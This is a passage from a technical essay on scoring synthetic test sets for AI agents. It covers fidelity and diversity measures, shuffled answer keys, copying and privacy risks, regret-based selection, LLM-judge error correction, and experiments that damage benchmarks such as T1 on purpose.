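The product depends only on the total W, not on how W divides between N and R. A set with F = 0.9 and D = 0.5 scores 0.45, and so does a set with F = 0.5 and D = 0.9. The first contains realistic requests but underrepresents much of what customers ask for, so it needs broader coverage. The second has the right spread of requests, but they don't sound like customers wrote them, so it needs more realistic ones.

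The four requests on the sheet of paper give an extreme case. The museum requests were at (0, 0) and (0, 1), the ball games were at (4, 0) and (4, 1), and κ is 2.28. Four copies of the request at (0, 0) have N = 0 and W = 2.28, so F = 1 and D = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. A set with the opposite fault has all four real points moved 2.28 units straight off the paper, as if a model had rewritten every request in legal English. Each moved point is still closest to the point it came from, so N = W = 2.28, F ≈ 0.37 and D = 1, and this set gets the same score as the four copies, 0.37.

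*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) traces the problem to symmetry. The distance between two datasets is the same in both directions, so it measures the size of a difference but not its direction. If the four museum copies were the real data and the four varied requests the synthetic set, W would still be 2.28, but all of that distance would be in N, because the synthetic ball games would resemble nothing in the real data.

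The product F × D has some advantages over an average. Replacing one museum copy with the garbled request at (10, 1) lowers it from 0.37 to 0.30, as it should, whereas the same swap raised the average of KNN-Precision and KNN-Recall. Also, because neither factor can exceed 1, a product of 0.95 guarantees that both are at least 0.95. But if thirteen measures between 0 and 1 average 0.95, one can be as low as 0.35.

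F × D also does not measure variety within the synthetic set. Suppose 90% of real customers want Boston, 10% want Austin, and the two requests are 1 unit apart, which makes κ = 0.18. A synthetic set of only Boston requests has D = exp(−0.1/0.18) = 0.57. A set split evenly between the two cities has D = exp(−0.4/0.18) = 0.11, because 40% of the weight has to move to match the real data. The more varied set therefore gets a much lower "diversity" score. This is sensible if the set is meant to replace real data, but backwards if the developer wants more Austin requests than the logs contain.

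### Right answers on the wrong tasks

Validity can collapse while both factors stay at 1. If we randomly shuffle the final outputs of the 225 conversations in T1 and leave every instruction and tool call in place, each output has a 1 in 225 chance of returning to its own task, so on average only one does. For example, a customer who asked about museums in Austin now gets a list of ball games in Miami.

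The collection of instructions and the collection of outputs are each the same as before, so every measure computed on one collection at a time keeps exactly the same value. These measures include KNN-Precision, KNN-Recall, FID and the Vendi Score, as well as F × D for the instructions and for the outputs. The tool-call measures don't change either, because the tool calls haven't moved.

The shuffle would affect only three of SynAE's nineteen measures. The Validity Rate for outputs would fall to nearly 0, because the judge reads each output next to its conversation. The difficulty gap for outputs would become very large, because a good agent's answers would no longer match the reference. Ranking agreement for outputs would depend mostly on chance, because all the agents would score close to 0. The Validity Rate for tool calls would not change. If a developer rescaled all nineteen measures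 to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them, a set that had full marks before the shuffle would still score 0.84 with almost every answer wrong, even if all three affected measures dropped to 0.

Shuffling an answer key does less damage when answers repeat often. The questions in ACP have yes-or-no answers, and if half the answers are yes, a shuffled key is still right half the time.

Researchers met the same difficulty with image generators that work from a label or caption. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) points out that FID is computed from the images alone, so a generator can ignore its instructions and still get a good score. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) proposes computing the Fréchet distance on each image and its condition together. An example with two tasks shows why this works. Let −1 stand for museums and +1 for ball games, in both the request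 and the answer. The correct pairs are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the swapped pairs are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). In both sets, the requests have mean 0 and variance 1, and so do the answers, so the Fréchet distance between the sets is 0 when computed on requests alone or answers alone. But the covariance between request and answer is 1 in the correct set and −1 in the swapped set, so the joint distance is 4.

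A joint distance detects the shuffle, but it can't replace a validity check. It penalises pairs that don't resemble real pairs, so a correct answer to a new kind of request would also increase the distance. Stating a budget as $5,000 instead of $500 would probably hardly change it.

A dataset can also be valid without fidelity or diversity. 225 copies of one correct car-repair conversation are fully valid, but they resemble nothing in T1 and have a Vendi Score of 1.

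### The perfect copy

When Wang and colleagues tested SynAE, they masked words in the T1 conversations and had a model fill in the blanks. With no words masked, the result is in effect a copy of T1, and they report ideal fidelity scores for it: distances of 0, KNN-Precision and KNN-Recall of 1, a difficulty gap of 0 and ranking agreement of 1. The copy also has the same validity and diversity as T1, so if T1 is good on both, the copy looks ideal on all three criteria.

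A copy of the real data is worthless as an addition to it. An agent that passes 90% of 225 items has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/225), or 2 percentage points. If the copy is appended, the agent still passes 90%, but the same formula with 450 items gives 1.4 points. The result appears more precise, although the developer has learned nothing. The developer could detect this from the Vendi Score of the combined set, which stays at 9.8 when every item is duplicated.

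Using the copy in place of confidential records does harm, because it publishes them. Alaa and colleagues assume that a generator invents a new sample with probability A and otherwise takes a real one and adds a little noise. Their authenticity score is an estimate of A. FID, by contrast, doesn't penalise copying. Vashist and colleagues computed it for 10,000 real photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million, and got 4.13. A program that had memorised less than 1% of the collection could therefore achieve a score that readers would normally take as a sign of a very strong generator.

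A developer can test whether a generator copies its training data by using a third sample of real records that the generator never saw. If the synthetic records are closer to the training records than these unseen records are, the generator is probably copying. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) describes this method, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) summarises it.

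Passing a distance-based test doesn't establish privacy, however. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) compares distance measures with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and finds the measures an inadequate guide to the risk. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) cites work in which attackers used the distances to reconstruct records. So privacy needs a separate test. For a developer who is replacing confidential data, averaging privacy with the other scores would be a mistake, because a higher fidelity score could then offset a leak.

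### Dominance and weights

Some datasets can be ranked without choosing weights for the criteria. One dataset dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Any average with positive weights then ranks it higher, and so does a product of positive scores. Vashist and colleagues illustrate three generators. The first makes realistic samples that cover the real data, the second covers the data but adds many unrealistic samples, and the third makes only realistic samples but misses part of the data. Any reasonable measure ranks the first highest because it dominates the other two.

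Dominance becomes rarer as the number of criteria grows. If each of m measures independently favoured one of two datasets with equal probability, one dataset would dominate with probability 2 × (½)ᵐ. That is one in four for three measures and less than one in 250,000 for nineteen. Real measures are correlated, so the true probability is higher, but a developer with nineteen measures shouldn't count on one dataset dominating.

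When each of two datasets beats the other on some criterion, which one gets the higher overall score depends on the weights. Suppose set A has a fidelity of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.6, while set B has 0.7 and 0.9. With equal weights, B wins by 0.80 to 0.75, but A wins if fidelity has more than 60% of the weight. Both weightings are reasonable, since the heavier weight on fidelity suits a developer who is replacing data and equal weights suit one who is adding to it.

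Rescaling also changes the weights, often unintentionally. In their radar charts, Wang and colleagues set the worst of the compared datasets to 20 on each measure and a perfect score to 100. If a developer scaled A and B this way and averaged the results, B would score 50 and A 47. Adding a set C that is worse than both, with a fidelity of 0.7 and a diversity of 0, would bring the diversity scores of A and B closer together. A would then score 71 and B 56, although neither dataset has changed. Wang and colleagues average normalised measures for their summaries, but they warn that this is not necessarily the most meaningful approach, because the measures may scale differently.

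A ready-made score like FID also has a built-in trade-off, though nobody chose it with a particular use in mind. FID ranks the image generator BigGAN above the newer IMM, even though Vashist and colleagues find IMM's pictures visibly more varied. FID may be right for some purpose, but we can't tell which one from the score.

### One decision, one loss

If a developer can consistently rank all the available datasets by preference, numbering them from worst to best gives a single score that agrees with all of those preferences. The ranking itself is best understood as coming from a decision.

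*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) works out a single score for simulators, LLM judges and other evaluators that stand in for real outcomes that are expensive to measure. The score is regret, the real success rate of the best available option minus that of the option the evaluator led the team to choose. For a developer who uses a synthetic test to pick an agent, regret is a single number, measured in success rate, that weights wrong answer keys, odd requests and repeated tasks by how much each worsens the choice.

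Regret can contradict the other measures, sometimes rightly. The synthetic version of T1 written at a temperature of 0.5 had a large difficulty gap and a ranking agreement of only 0.5, but it put Agent 1 first, as the real tasks did. Its regret is therefore 0, and the gap doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know which agent to ship. Ranking agreement would also have been 0.5 if the set had swapped the top two agents, but the developer could then have shipped a much worse agent.

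This is a strong argument, and I can't see a good reply to it as long as the decision is fixed. But the same dataset can lead to a different loss when the decision changes. If Agent 1 were too expensive to run, the same synthetic set would favour Agent 2 over Agent 3, and the developer would lose 32.4 points of real success (96.0% minus 63.6%). Viola found the same sensitivity in robotics. Using one simulator to choose among all six available robot policies lost 1.7 points per task, but using it to choose between the least favourable pair on each task lost 14.2 points.

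Two decisions about the same agents can also conflict. Suppose a developer has agents A and B and two kinds of task. They could send each kind of task to the agent that is better at it, or ship a single agent for both. The table gives success rates in per cent on the real tasks and on three imaginary synthetic sets. It also shows how many percentage points of real success the developer would lose by relying on each synthetic set.

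| Test set | Museum tasks (A / B) | Sports tasks (A / B) | Mean (A / B) | Loss, agent chosen per task | Loss, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90 / 80 | 50 / 80 | 70 / 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic 1 | 95 / 20 | 50 / 60 | 72.5 / 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Synthetic 2 | 10 / 90 | 60 / 50 | 35 / 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Synthetic 3 | 50 / 60 | 90 / 20 | 70 / 40 | 20 | 10 |

Both losses rise from the real set to Synthetic 3, but one rises and the other falls from Synthetic 1 to Synthetic 2. No score can therefore move steadily with both losses across all four rows. Viola proves the general result for two or more options. So even a developer who cares only about good decisions needs one number per decision.

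### The missing real results

The larger difficulty is practical. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), which concerns choosing among classifiers, defines regret as

Regret = (1/n) Σ [L(chosen model's answer, yᵢ) − L(best model's answer, yᵢ)],

where L is the loss on one item and yᵢ is that item's true label. The formula needs the true labels twice, once to score the chosen model and once to find out which model was best. For agents, it needs their success rates on real tasks. A developer who had those would choose the agent directly and would have no use for the synthetic set. *Position* makes the general point that a proxy measure is only worth having when the measure of real interest is impractical to compute.

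The usual substitute is to check the evaluator once against real outcomes and report a correlation. Viola calculates the largest regret compatible with a given correlation. With five options, the correlation must reach about 0.9995 to guarantee that choosing the option the evaluator scores highest for each task loses no more than five points. None of the 51 correlations in eleven robotics papers is that high, and the highest, 0.995, still allows a loss of 14.4 points. A high score is also possible without skill. Viola cites John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, which were 96.6% correct, when forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

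A developer with limited real data can use the synthetic test to draw up a shortlist and run only the shortlisted agents on real tasks. By Viola's estimate, this would save between 21% and 100% of the hardware trials in seven of eight robot validations, provided the published success rates were exact. They usually aren't, because each is based on a modest number of trials. For a five-point guarantee to carry over to new tasks, even an evaluator that was perfect on the published tasks would need at least 120 of them, drawn at random. Most teams that turn to synthetic data have fewer labelled real tasks than that.

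These guarantees are worst cases, though, and actual losses can be far smaller. For WorldGym, a learned simulator for robots, the correlation allows a loss of 44.7 points per task, but the simulator's actual choices lost 1.2. The shuffled outputs, the verbatim copy and the lifted requests are also constructed cases. They prove that validity, fidelity and diversity need not rise and fall together, but not how often they diverge. A weak generator may well write wrong keys, unnatural requests and many repeats together. If the three criteria always rose and fell together, one dataset would dominate in every comparison, and any sensible average would rank it first.

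## Tests of the measures on data with known answers

Developers must measure validity, fidelity and diversity to see whether they diverge in practice, so the measures need testing first. One way to test them is to build two datasets whose relation is known in advance, for example by leaving half of one dataset's clusters out of the other, and check whether each measure gives the right result.

### Artificial points with a right answer

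In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar test six pairs of measures, each with one measure of fidelity and one of coverage (which they call diversity). Their six requirements are that a measure should serve a clear purpose, have few adjustable settings, work with the amount of data available, have known upper and lower bounds, stay the same when irrelevant things such as units change, and run in reasonable time. All twelve measures run fast enough, so the tests cover the other five requirements.

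In the simplest test, the real points come from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in one or more dimensions) and the synthetic points from a copy whose centre moves from far on one side, through exact overlap, to far on the other. A measure meets the purpose criterion if it rises towards the overlap and falls afterwards. To meet the bounds criterion, it must also come within 0.05 of 0 at both ends and of 1 in the middle, in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. Other tests add an outlier, drop or invent clusters, or put the real and synthetic points on separate shapes, such as a sphere and a ring around it.

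Each measure faces 30 pass-or-fail criteria. The totals are:

| Pair of measures (fidelity / coverage) | Fidelity measure, passes out of 30 | Coverage measure, passes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| KNN-Precision / KNN-Recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density / coverage | 18 | 13 |
| Integrated α-precision / β-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover / recall cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision / recall | 10 | 9 |
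| Probabilistic precision / recall | 13 | 10 |

The fidelity measures pass 73 of 180 criteria and the coverage measures 63 of 180. SynAE uses the pair in the first row, which does worse than density and coverage.

The measures are better at rising and falling when they should than at reaching the right values. They pass 71 of 168 criteria about purpose (42%) but only 51 of 156 about bounds (33%). All twelve rise and fall correctly as the Gaussian slides past, but only four come close to the expected values of 0, 1 and 0. Integrated α-precision, for example, peaks at about 0.5 in 64 dimensions, a value that indicates bad data in fewer dimensions. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can establish whether a dataset is good in absolute terms. A developer who requires "KNN-Precision above 0.8" before using a synthetic set therefore can't assume that the threshold means the same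 thing for every dataset.

### Two failures worked through

In one test, the real points are standard Gaussian in every dimension, and the synthetic points differ only in their first coordinate, which is centred on 6 instead of 0. The two sets barely overlap, so every measure should be close to 0 however many identical dimensions there are, but all twelve measures fail this test.

This happens because the shift adds little to the distance between points. The squared distance between two points from the same set averages 2 per dimension, or 768 in 384 dimensions, the size of a common sentence embedding. For a real and a synthetic point, the shifted coordinate adds 6² = 36, giving 804, so the typical distance grows by only about 2%, from 27.7 to 28.4. The squared distance also varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 55, more than the 36 that the shift adds. The parallel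 with the $5,000 filter is loose, because an embedding doesn't reserve one dimension for the budget. But the calculation shows how a difference that makes an item useless can have little effect on a distance that also covers everything else about the item.

Another test puts the real points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and the synthetic points on a smaller or larger sphere with the same centre. The two surfaces never touch, so every measure should again be close to 0 when the radii are very different. In 128 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so two real points are typically √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. If the synthetic sphere has radius 0.1, a synthetic point is typically √(1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.00 from a real point, which is closer than real points usually are to one another. The synthetic points therefore fall inside the real points' circles, and KNN-Precision is close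 to 1 when it should be close to 0.

With a synthetic radius of 1.9, KNN-Precision is right and KNN-Recall is wrong. Real and synthetic points are now √(1 + 3.61) ≈ 2.15 apart, too far for the real circles. But the synthetic points are typically 1.9 × 1.41 ≈ 2.69 from each other, so their circles are large enough to contain the real points. (Nearest neighbours are somewhat closer than these typical distances, though not by enough to change either result.)

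The small sphere is the more worrying case for synthetic tests because a language model asked for typical customer requests may well write bland ones. These lie closer to the average of the real data than any real request does. KNN-Precision could then be excellent even though none of the requests sound like they came from an actual customer.

Symmetric precision was designed to fix this. It takes the lower of KNN-Precision and a mirror-image version of KNN-Precision, and it passes the sphere test. But it fails all three tests in which clusters are deliberately dropped, while KNN-Precision passes them.

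### Do the failures rule out using several measures?

Räisä and colleagues argue that all current measures are flawed, but some of their criteria are debatable. In one test, the real and synthetic points fill two unit cubes that share 20% of their volume, and a measure meets the "purpose" criterion only if its score is near 0.2. In 64 dimensions, these cubes are offset by 0.025 along each axis, which puts their centres 0.2 apart, while two random points in the same cube are about 3.3 apart. Most developers would call these datasets nearly identical, so a high score seems reasonable. In another test, one set is a copy of the other rounded to whole numbers, and the measures mostly fail when the rounding is very fine relative to the spread of the data.

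Even with both kinds of test left out, the fidelity measures would pass only 69 of 144 criteria and the coverage measures 63 of 144, both less than half. Räisä and colleagues answer the objection that some of their tests are irrelevant by saying that too many would have to be excluded, and these counts support that answer.

A more serious limitation is that none of the tests use text. Räisä and colleagues argue that a measure which fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That is plausible, but success on constructed data doesn't always predict success on real data, and the same may be true of failure. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, studied this for measures that compare a single text with a reference. They had language models damage reference texts at six levels of severity, ranked the measures by how well they tracked the damage,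 and compared this ranking with one based on human judgments. The two rankings correlated at up to 0.96 in Czech question answering, but at 0.28 to 0.49 in translation from English to Czech.

Small sample sizes make these problems worse for agent tests. Most of the artificial datasets have 1,000 points. When the real and synthetic sets grew together, none of the twelve measures had stabilized by that size, and T1 is smaller still, with 225 conversations.

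These results are a strong reason not to trust any one measure, but a weaker reason not to use several. For fidelity, 23 of the 30 criteria are passed by at least one of the six measures, while the best single measure passes 18. For coverage, the figures are 21 and 13. If a developer computes several measures, at least one is more likely to detect a fault, but the developer still has to work out which one to believe. Räisä and colleagues advise computing every suitable measure and checking whether they lead to the same conclusion.

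Agreement among these measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely on Euclidean distances and can fail together, as they do in the test with a single shifted dimension. Comparing tool names, counting labelled categories or checking the answer key adds more evidence, since each uses different information. Averaging is a poor way to combine several flawed measures because it keeps their errors and hides the disagreement that would have warned the developer.

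### Known topics in real text

Researchers can also build tests with known answers from real text. Wang, Manole and colleagues tested the two factors of their transport distance, F for fidelity and D for coverage, on M2D2, a collection of academic papers and Wikipedia articles sorted by subject. They drew ten groups of ten categories, five groups from each source. They used half the text in each category as the reference and built ten datasets per group from the other half, the first with one category, the second with two, and so on up to ten.

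Every category is in the reference, so adding categories should raise coverage and leave fidelity unchanged. Coverage rose in all ten groups, by 0.013 to 0.025 per category. Fidelity changed by at most 0.0054 per category, and the change was statistically significant in only two groups. Nearest-neighbour precision and recall gave similar results on the Wikipedia groups, which is some evidence that such measures can be useful on text despite their failures on artificial spheres.

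To test whether F detects a loss of fidelity, Wang, Manole and colleagues replaced the reference categories one at a time with unrelated ones. They swapped computer science papers for papers on physics, philosophy and art, and scientific Wikipedia articles for articles on culture and history. F fell by 0.0096 per category replaced for the papers and 0.0093 for Wikipedia (p < 0.001 for both).

The score falls, as it should, but replacing all ten categories lowers it by only about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who saw that drop without knowing its cause would probably not guess that the whole subject matter had changed. So the problem with absolute values in *Position* also seems to affect real text, even with a measure that the paper did not test.

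### Seven problems rewritten a thousand times

The other experiment by Wang, Manole and colleagues is closer to how developers make synthetic tests. The training set of GSM8K has about 7,400 grade-school maths word problems. The researchers picked between 0.1% and 10% of these as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write new problems with the same structure as each seed. It wrote 999 rewrites of each problem in the smallest selection, which had about seven problems, and nine of each problem in the largest, so all seven synthetic datasets were about the same size. Names and settings varied between rewrites, but the mathematical structure mostly stayed the same.

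Rewriting a problem changes its style, so a comparison with the original GSM8K would have mixed differences in style with the differences in structure that the experiment was about. The reference was therefore also synthetic, with one rewrite of every training problem. A developer who compares a model-written test with real conversations can't separate style from structure so easily. A low fidelity score could just mean that the model writes more politely than customers do.

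Coverage rose with the number of seeds, while fidelity stayed about the same, as the researchers had intended. They then trained a small language model on each dataset and tested it on real GSM8K problems. Coverage had a correlation of 0.973 with accuracy. Fidelity had a correlation of −0.670, which was not statistically significant with only seven datasets.

The correlation of 0.973 between coverage and accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the seven datasets differ mainly in the number of seeds, and both coverage and accuracy rise with that number. Anything else that rose steadily along the series, including the number of seeds itself, would also have correlated highly with accuracy. The experiment shows that coverage responds to a lack of variety that is hard to see on the surface, but not that it would predict accuracy for datasets that differ in other ways.

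The result is also about training rather than evaluation, because none of the accuracies in this experiment were measured on a synthetic test set. A model trained on variants of seven problems learns too little about the rest, but a test made from such variants could still give a score close to the right one by luck, since the score depends on which seven problems the developer picked.

### Diversity as people see it

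The Vendi Score and other reference-free measures need a different kind of known answer, because there is no real dataset to compare with. Researchers often use the generating model's temperature, assuming that text written at a higher temperature is more varied. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) reports high rank correlations with temperature for its own measure and all the alternatives tested. Temperature is a convenient but imperfect reference, since a very high setting produces nonsense, which also raises the Vendi Score.

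Human judgment is a better reference. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators compared sets of research proposals written by language models. The Vendi Score agreed with the majority of annotators 87% of the time, more often than any other measure tried. The annotators also checked that the proposals were coherent, on topic and plausible, and every set passed. Because the 87% comes only from valid sets, it supports using the Vendi Score after a validity check, but not in place of one.

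The choice of embedding model seems to matter less for comparisons than for absolute values. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recomputed Vendi Scores with five embedding models, for one language model on one benchmark of ideas, and found that its main conclusions about which generation methods were more diverse still held. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) had more mixed results. Its new measure predicted temperature better than the other measures tested with every embedding model, but when the measures were compared against human ratings, it did best on every task only with two recent embedding models.

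### How often the validity judge is right

Wang and colleagues tested SynAE's validity judge, a small model called Mistral-7B-Instruct, on 100 randomly chosen synthetic T1 samples that people also labeled as valid or invalid. They report an F1 score of 0.86 and a Cohen's κ of 0.61 between the judge's decisions and the human labels, and describe this as substantial agreement.

F1 is twice the number of items that both the judge and the human accept, divided by the total number of acceptances by either. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected from two raters who assign labels independently, then

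κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues don't publish the underlying counts, but the following hypothetical counts give both of their figures:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human says valid** | 55 | 6 |
| **Human says invalid** | 12 | 27 |

The judge accepts 67 of the 100 items, the human accepts 61, and both accept 55, so F1 is 2 × 55/(67 + 61) = 0.86. They agree on 82 items, including the 27 that both reject. Independent raters with the same acceptance rates would agree on 0.67 × 0.61 + 0.33 × 0.39 = 54% of items, so κ is (0.82 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.61.

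With these counts, an F1 of 0.86 is a modest result, because a judge that accepted every item would score 2 × 61/(100 + 61) = 0.76, although its κ would be 0. With only 100 items, κ is also uncertain by about 0.16 in either direction. Any counts that fit both figures include about 18 disagreements, but the figures don't determine how many of these are invalid items that the judge accepted and how many are valid items that it rejected.

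The judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of error. When Wang and colleagues planted wrong arguments and outputs in T1, the Validity Rate fell by about one percentage point for every 1% of items they altered, so the judge caught nearly all the planted errors. These are probably cruder than the errors a generating model makes. On ACP, the planning benchmark, the judge rejected too many valid items. It accepted only 62.7% of items even when no words were masked and the answers were the benchmark's own. The judge is a small model, and its inability to solve planning problems is a much more likely explanation than errors in over a third of the benchmark's answers.

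### How judge errors shrink differences

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of valid items and rejects 70% of invalid ones, roughly the rates in the hypothetical counts. If 80% of a dataset is valid, the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 78% of it. If 50% is valid, the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%, so a true difference of 30 points in validity appears as a difference of 18 points in the acceptance rate.

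*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula. If θ is the true share of valid items, q₁ the share of valid items that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of invalid items that it rejects, then the observed rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

The judge's errors multiply differences in θ by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0.6 in the example. The order of the two datasets doesn't change as long as the judge has the same error rates on both, so the errors matter little to a developer who only compares validity.

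The judge's shrinking of validity differences does more harm when validity is averaged with fidelity. Suppose dataset A has a validity of 0.8 and a fidelity of 0.7, while B has 0.5 and 0.95. With equal weights, A has the higher true average, 0.75 against 0.725. But if the judge estimates validity as 0.78 for A and 0.60 for B, the averages become 0.74 and 0.775. The developer would then pick B, where half the answer keys are wrong, because the judge's errors have in effect reduced the weight on validity.

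Solving the formula for θ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A reading of 78% becomes (0.78 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.80, which is the correct value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, a sample of items that people have also labelled.

The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because it divides every error by J. With 225 items to judge and the 100 hypothetical labelled items for calibration, the standard error of the corrected 80% is about 7 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 66% to 94%, which is too wide to distinguish between most of the datasets a developer would seriously consider. A better judge or more human labels would narrow the interval.

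*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same calibration for systems on which the judge has different error rates. Suppose a second dataset is also 80% valid but comes from a stronger generator, and the judge rejects only 50% of its invalid items because the mistakes are more plausible. The judge accepts 82% of the dataset, and the old calibration gives an estimated validity of (0.82 − 0.3)/0.6 = 87%. The second dataset appears 7 points more valid than the first only because the judge misses more of its errors. Developers comparing generators therefore need human labels for each generator's output.

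### Judges that check benchmark items

In other tests, how well judges do depends on the task and on what information they have. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a finding from the judge benchmark VerifyBench that judges lose 5 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when they can't see a reference answer. SynAE's validity judge has no reference answer to rely on, because the reference answer is what it checks.

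Some model-checked labels hold up well under human review. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own knowledge, one author audited 420 items that a model had written and verified. The human and automated labels differed on 42 items, 40 of them because software had failed to extract the response correctly.

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) asked three recent language models to choose the more natural sentence in each of 348 English pairs. The benchmark labels one sentence in each pair as acceptable, and about 20 people also judged each pair. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label most people didn't support, while a single human judge caught 47%.

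Both results are possible because nearly all the labels are right, so a judge that rarely objects will agree with people almost all the time. Suppose a judge accepts 99% of sound items and catches 10% of unsound ones. It would rate datasets that are 80% and 50% valid as 97% and 94.5% valid, and a developer would probably conclude that both were fine. Only 19 of the English pairs had unsupported labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the models came closer to the performance of a single person, catching 38% to 46% of unsupported labels where the person caught 50%. An unsupported label may also reflect a difference in dialect rather than a mistake.

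When the models were shown the intended label and asked whether native speakers would agree with it, the catch rate on the English pairs rose to between 28% and 40%, but false alarms also increased. This approach is closer to SynAE's method.

The pairs that the judge wrongly flagged tended to be harder for models. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller language models on the English and French pairs that people had supported. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs that their main judge had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. Both differences were smaller in Dutch (13.4 and 1.6 points). The order of the models hardly changed. A developer who uses a judge to clean up a synthetic test may therefore raise its Validity Rate but widen the difficulty gap. Tang and Qu recommend sending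 flagged items to people instead of deleting them.

Another approach is to look for bad questions in the pattern of models' results, without reading the questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flags questions that models with high total scores tend to get wrong and models with low scores tend to get right. Across nine benchmarks, human experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. That figure measures precision, not the share of invalid questions found, and on GSM8K each of the statistical signals missed some of them.

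The method assumes that all the questions measure one underlying ability. Truong and colleagues show that even sound questions can correlate negatively if they draw on very different skills. In a test made mostly of flight searches, a few sound questions about negotiating a refund could look like mistakes because they need a different skill. A developer who deleted them without reading them would lose some of the test's diversity.

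## Experiments that damage a real dataset on purpose

Tests on artificial points and sorted texts check one or two measures at a time. To see how all of SynAE's measures behave together on agent trajectories, Wang and colleagues treated three existing benchmarks as real data and damaged them by known amounts. They used the 225 conversations from T1, 260 questions from ACP, and 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, such as file operations and travel booking. If one measure reacts to a kind of damage and another doesn't, a developer who computed only the second would miss the fault.

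### Four kinds of damage

Blank filling hides each token (a word or part of a word) of the instructions with probability p and has a language model fill the gaps. For example, a customer who wanted art in Memphis may now want food in Miami. Hiding more tokens should make the result less like the original and so lower its fidelity.

Oversampling repeats one conversation until it makes up a fraction r of the set. The rest of the set is other conversations from the benchmark. This should lower diversity and coverage without making any request less realistic.

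In-context generation prompts a model with k conversations from the benchmark to write a new one like them. With k = 0, the prompt contains no examples, so fidelity should be poor. With k = 1, 3 or 5, the examples are either the same every time, which should limit diversity, or drawn at random for each new conversation.

These three methods change the customer's side of the item, so the old tool calls and outputs may no longer match it. Wang and colleagues therefore describe using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write new ones. This complicates the results, since a measure's score may change because Llama wrote the tool calls and not because of the damage.

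Invalidation keeps every instruction unchanged but, in a fraction v of the items, replaces the tool inputs or outputs with ones that don't satisfy the request, so only validity should fall. The judge caught nearly all the errors planted in T1, but the experiment is weak evidence on how often it rejects sound items. T1 has no final outputs of its own, so Wang and colleagues had a language model write them, and an LLM judge then removed the items it considered invalid. This filter had probably already removed most of the sound items that the judge would have rejected in the experiment.

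Wang and colleagues report only the Validity Rate for invalidation, so the experiment doesn't test whether the other measures stay the same when the answer keys are wrong. The tool-call measures certainly would, because invalidation changes only the tools' inputs in a tool call, and these measures don't depend on inputs.

### One conversation, 225 times

The table gives results for seven versions of T1. Precision and recall are for the final outputs, while the Vendi Score and Attribute Diversity are for the conversations.

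| Version of T1 | KNN-Precision | KNN-Recall | Vendi Score | Attribute Diversity | Difficulty gap | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 1 | 9.8 | 4.26 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Half the tokens masked | 0.498 | 0.791 | 14.9 | 4.22 | 0.056 | 1.0 |
| 90% of tokens masked | 0.240 | 0.693 | 25.0 | 2.55 | 0.160 | 1.0 |
| One conversation fills half the set | 0.984 | 0.724 | 4.8 | 2.66 | 0.053 | 1.0 |
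| One conversation throughout | 0.992 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.183 | 1.0 |
| Written without examples (k = 0) | 0.044 | 0.164 | 21.8 | 0.84 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| Written from five random examples | 0.471 | 0.707 | 10.4 | 4.31 | 0.138 | 1.0 |

When the whole set consists of copies of one conversation, nearly every output still resembles a real one and the three agents still rank in the right order. A developer who checked only precision and ranking agreement would accept a test that contains a single request. KNN-Recall falls to 1 in 225 and the Vendi Score to 1, so either would reveal the problem.

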